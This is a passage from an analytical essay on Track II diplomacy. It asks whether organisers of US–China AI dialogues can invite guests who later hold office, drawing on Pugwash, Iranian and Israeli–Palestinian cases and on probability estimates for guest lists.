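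Two Americans, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and entered the White House within weeks, Wiesner as President Kennedy's science adviser and Rostow as his deputy national security adviser. In Moscow, according to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who also worked for Kennedy, Rostow urged a senior Soviet diplomat to free two American airmen whose plane the Soviet Union had shot down. The Soviet government released them a few days after Kennedy's inauguration, although it had its own reasons to seek good relations with a new president.

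This case is weak evidence that organisers can spot talent early, because Kennedy had won the election about three weeks before the conference opened and both men had advised him. The Soviet hosts could treat them almost as officials. Wiesner's later record is better evidence that an alumnus can help. When the two governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, Pugwash scientists suggested replacing some inspectors with sealed seismic detectors. Founders Pledge reports that Wiesner, by then in office, credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. The governments never used the detectors, but the idea helped get the talks moving again before the test ban treaty of 1963.

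Henry Kissinger's rise was much harder to foresee. He received an invitation to Prague through Pugwash, and in 1967 a Czech contact there told him that Moscow feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Kissinger's patron, Nelson Rockefeller, then lost the Republican nomination to Richard Nixon, and an organiser might reasonably have concluded that Kissinger would not hold power. But Nixon made him national security adviser in 1969. Founders Pledge doubts that the Prague conversation changed American policy, since Kissinger knew enough diplomatic history to think of playing Moscow and Beijing against each other on his own.

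Iran shows how a guest list can go badly wrong, and how it can recover. Under President Mohammad Khatami, from 1997 to 2005, the same group of reform-minded diplomats, advisers and scholars attended most unofficial talks with Americans. In the autumn of 2007 Iran's foreign minister told a group of Americans that Tehran was suspending its part in the talks and would change its team to match the new balance of power. DiMaggio reports in *Track II Diplomacy*, a chapter written in 2010, that by early 2008 hardliners had begun accusing the reformers of a pro-American agenda. Most of the reformers faced censure and some faced prosecution. Their replacements were conservatives with little experience of the United States.

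An organiser who reviewed the Iranian guests in 2010 would have seen very few results from a decade of meetings. In 2013 Hassan Rouhani won the presidency and made Mohammad Javad Zarif, a veteran of Track II talks with Americans, his foreign minister. But Zarif had been Iran's ambassador to the United Nations from 2002 to 2007, so he was an official who had fallen from favour and returned, not someone an organiser had discovered. DiMaggio notes that several American participants had already taken key posts under President Obama.

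Other organisers have aimed at younger people. Roberts writes that both sides of the US–China nuclear dialogue used it to develop "successor generation interest and expertise". Younger participants are unlikely to be useful quickly, since a 30-year-old who sat in on a round in 2010 would only now, at 46, be about the age at which Americans become deputy assistant secretaries. Roberts reached that rank, but he was already a well-known specialist. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a network that NTI and its partners launched in 2014 for Russians, Europeans and Americans, with 80 members in their twenties and thirties.

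The later careers of people from the US–China AI dialogues are harder to trace. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have lasted through two changes of party in the White House, in 2021 and 2025, so some early members may well have moved into government. Colin Kahl moved from government to the talks, and would count as a future influential only if he went back. Organisers could publish the number of past members who have taken office without naming them. Outsiders can count this themselves for the digital economy dialogue, because its list of delegates is published.

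### Did the talks make any difference?

Organisers invite people who seem likely to rise, so it proves little when some of them do. Suppose 60 of Kelman's 400 participants, or 15 per cent, later held high office. That figure would mean little without the corresponding percentage for equally prominent Israelis and Palestinians who never met him.

A participant who later becomes foreign minister is a useful contact for an organiser, even if the talks did not cause the promotion. The evidence is weakest on the question that matters, which is whether the minister behaves differently because of the talks. Organisers tend to conflate the claim that a workshop changes its participants with the claim that those participants then change the conflict. Rouhana separates the two and considers the second much harder to demonstrate.

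The Iranian group also shows the problem with the first claim. Most of its members had studied in the United States, and they believed better relations would serve Iran. If one of them later argued for a deal with Washington, the talks might have taught them how to make the argument, but they already wanted to make it.

Accounts of successful talks also tend to name the participants who later gained power and leave out everyone else. Some guests never gain power, and others do but turn hostile, perhaps because of what they heard. Founders Pledge points out that dialogues can lower trust as well as raise it, and that a participant may come home rightly convinced that the other side is dishonest. If an American spent three years learning where Chinese laboratories are weak and then took a job tightening export controls, the talks would have an influential alumnus, but a Chinese organiser would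 hardly count that as a success.

A better method is to follow everyone over time. *Tracing the Long-Term Impacts of a Generation of Israeli–Palestinian Youth Encounters* (Ross and Lazarus, 2015) studied what participants in youth programmes did for peace in later years, as the conflict became harder to solve. Organisers of AI talks could do something similar with little effort. They could record each guest's opinions before the first meeting, then compare those who came with those who accepted but could not travel because of a refused visa or a clash of dates. The second group would be small, but the organisers would have thought its members equally promising.

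### The arithmetic of invitations

Nobody can predict individual careers well, so organisers have to invite enough people to make it likely that at least one will hold power later. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose they invite 20 people, each with a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching a post that matters for AI policy. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 88 per cent. If only the next two years count, and each guest's chance in that time is 3 per cent, the figure falls to about 46 per cent.

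The calculation also assumes that guests' chances of getting a post are independent, which is plainly false in Washington. A new president fills thousands of posts, mostly with people from one party. Suppose all 20 guests are Americans who depend on the same party, which has an even chance of winning the next election. Each guest has a 20 per cent chance of a post if it wins and none if it loses. Each guest's overall chance is still 10 per cent, so the organisers can still expect an average of two guests in office, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the party loses and none of them gets a post.

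| Who is on the list | At least one in office eventually | The same, within the shorter period |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people with unrelated prospects | 88% | 46% |
| 20 Americans who all depend on one party | 49% | 35% |
| 10 Americans from each party | 89% | 46% |
| 10 Americans and 10 Chinese, with at least one needed in each government | 42% | 7% |

The second and third rows assume that an election falls within the period. Splitting the list between the parties restores the chance to its original level, and the only extra work is finding the guests. The last row matters most for these talks because, in the cases Çuhadar compared, ideas had less effect when they reached the negotiations from only one side.

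Careers in China are linked too, but by patronage rather than elections, so the fall of one patron can end the prospects of everyone who worked for him. Foreign organisers also have less say over the Chinese participants, because their Chinese partner usually chooses its own delegation, much as Tehran chose the people who replaced the reformers.

Inviting more people would raise the chance that at least one later holds office, but probably make the talks worse. Kelman's workshops usually had three to six people from each side, since people speak more freely in a small group. If twelve guests each have a 10 per cent chance of being in office, the chance that at least one will be is 72 per cent, compared with 31 per cent over the shorter period. Bringing in new people each time would raise both figures, but the nuclear dialogue suffered when newcomers kept taking it back to old subjects.

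Some guests who reach office may not be useful there. If half of those who rise have forgotten the talks, lost touch or changed their minds, each guest's chance of reaching office and still being useful is 5 per cent. The original 88 per cent then falls to 64, and the 46 per cent for the shorter period falls to 26.

### Is there enough time?

Ben-Simon's timescale of 38 years would be too long to help people worried about AI. The heads of several leading AI companies expect AI systems to match people in most intellectual work within a few years. If they are right, governments may make their most important decisions about such systems before today's graduate students have left their first jobs.

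A two-year deadline set in December 2026 would expire in December 2028, a month before the next president takes office. A Democrat waiting for a change of administration has almost no chance of an executive post before then, while a Republican might get one within a month. In China, the Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in 2027, and new government appointments normally follow the next spring, so some Chinese guests could be promoted sooner.

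Organisers with a short deadline would do better to look for people whose appointment is already likely, as Wiesner's and Rostow's were. Many such people will next be easy to identify in Washington between the November 2028 election and the January 2029 inauguration. Organisers could also look to AI companies, where a researcher's promotion to head of safety doesn't depend on the timing of elections.

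The slower approach still makes sense for work that will take a decade, such as agreeing on how to inspect data centres. It also guards against the forecasts being wrong. Even if they are right, two governments with very powerful AI would still need officials who know each other.

### Will the invitation hurt the guest?

The Iranian reformers are the clearest example of how contact with a rival can damage the careers that organisers hope to benefit from. Steven Bloomfield, a former Harvard colleague of Kelman's, recalls in Nicholasen's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman* that Kelman's guests also faced some danger if others learned they had been in the same room as the other side. For a time, Israeli law restricted meetings with PLO members.

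If attending the talks cuts each guest's chance of office from 10 per cent to 6, the organisers' chance of having at least one of 20 guests in office drops from 88 to 71 per cent. The organisers can tolerate that drop, but the damage to careers falls on the guests, who may not have realised the risk.

Kelman tried to reduce the risk by getting leaders' approval. He met the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, in Beirut in 1980, partly so that Arafat would agree when Palestinians asked to attend. Approval protects people only while the leader who gave it stays in power, as the Iranians discovered, and a guest who has asked permission may feel less free to speak. Seeking approval is still better than secrecy. Michael Flynn lost his job as President Trump's national security adviser in February 2017 after misleading colleagues about calls with the Russian ambassador during the transition. He could more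 easily have kept his job if he had told them the truth about the calls. An American who hopes for a post should keep a record of every meeting and be ready to show it to the people who check nominees.

A scholar who hopes for office may also be nearly as guarded as a serving official, without any of the official's access. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing people who are content to stay in their present careers, though such people are less likely to reach office.

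### Does the guest list favour one party?

Founders Pledge reports that some Track II dialogues seem to have a "slight liberal bias", and recommends inviting more people from the right. It adds that Republican presidents have found it easier than Democrats to get treaties through the Senate. A group of Democrats who expect to return to office could also look as if it were running a rival foreign policy, which would give a Republican administration a reason to obstruct or ignore the talks.

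Organisers can improve their odds by inviting people from both parties, though this may be difficult. A young Republican who hopes to work for a president suspicious of think tanks may decline a trip to Beijing that a Democrat would accept, and the Republicans who accept may be those with the least chance of a post. Meeting in a third country, as the Brookings–Tsinghua group has done, makes the trip easier to defend. Organisers could also ask a Republican to help choose the guests, since a Democrat may not know which Republicans are likely to rise.
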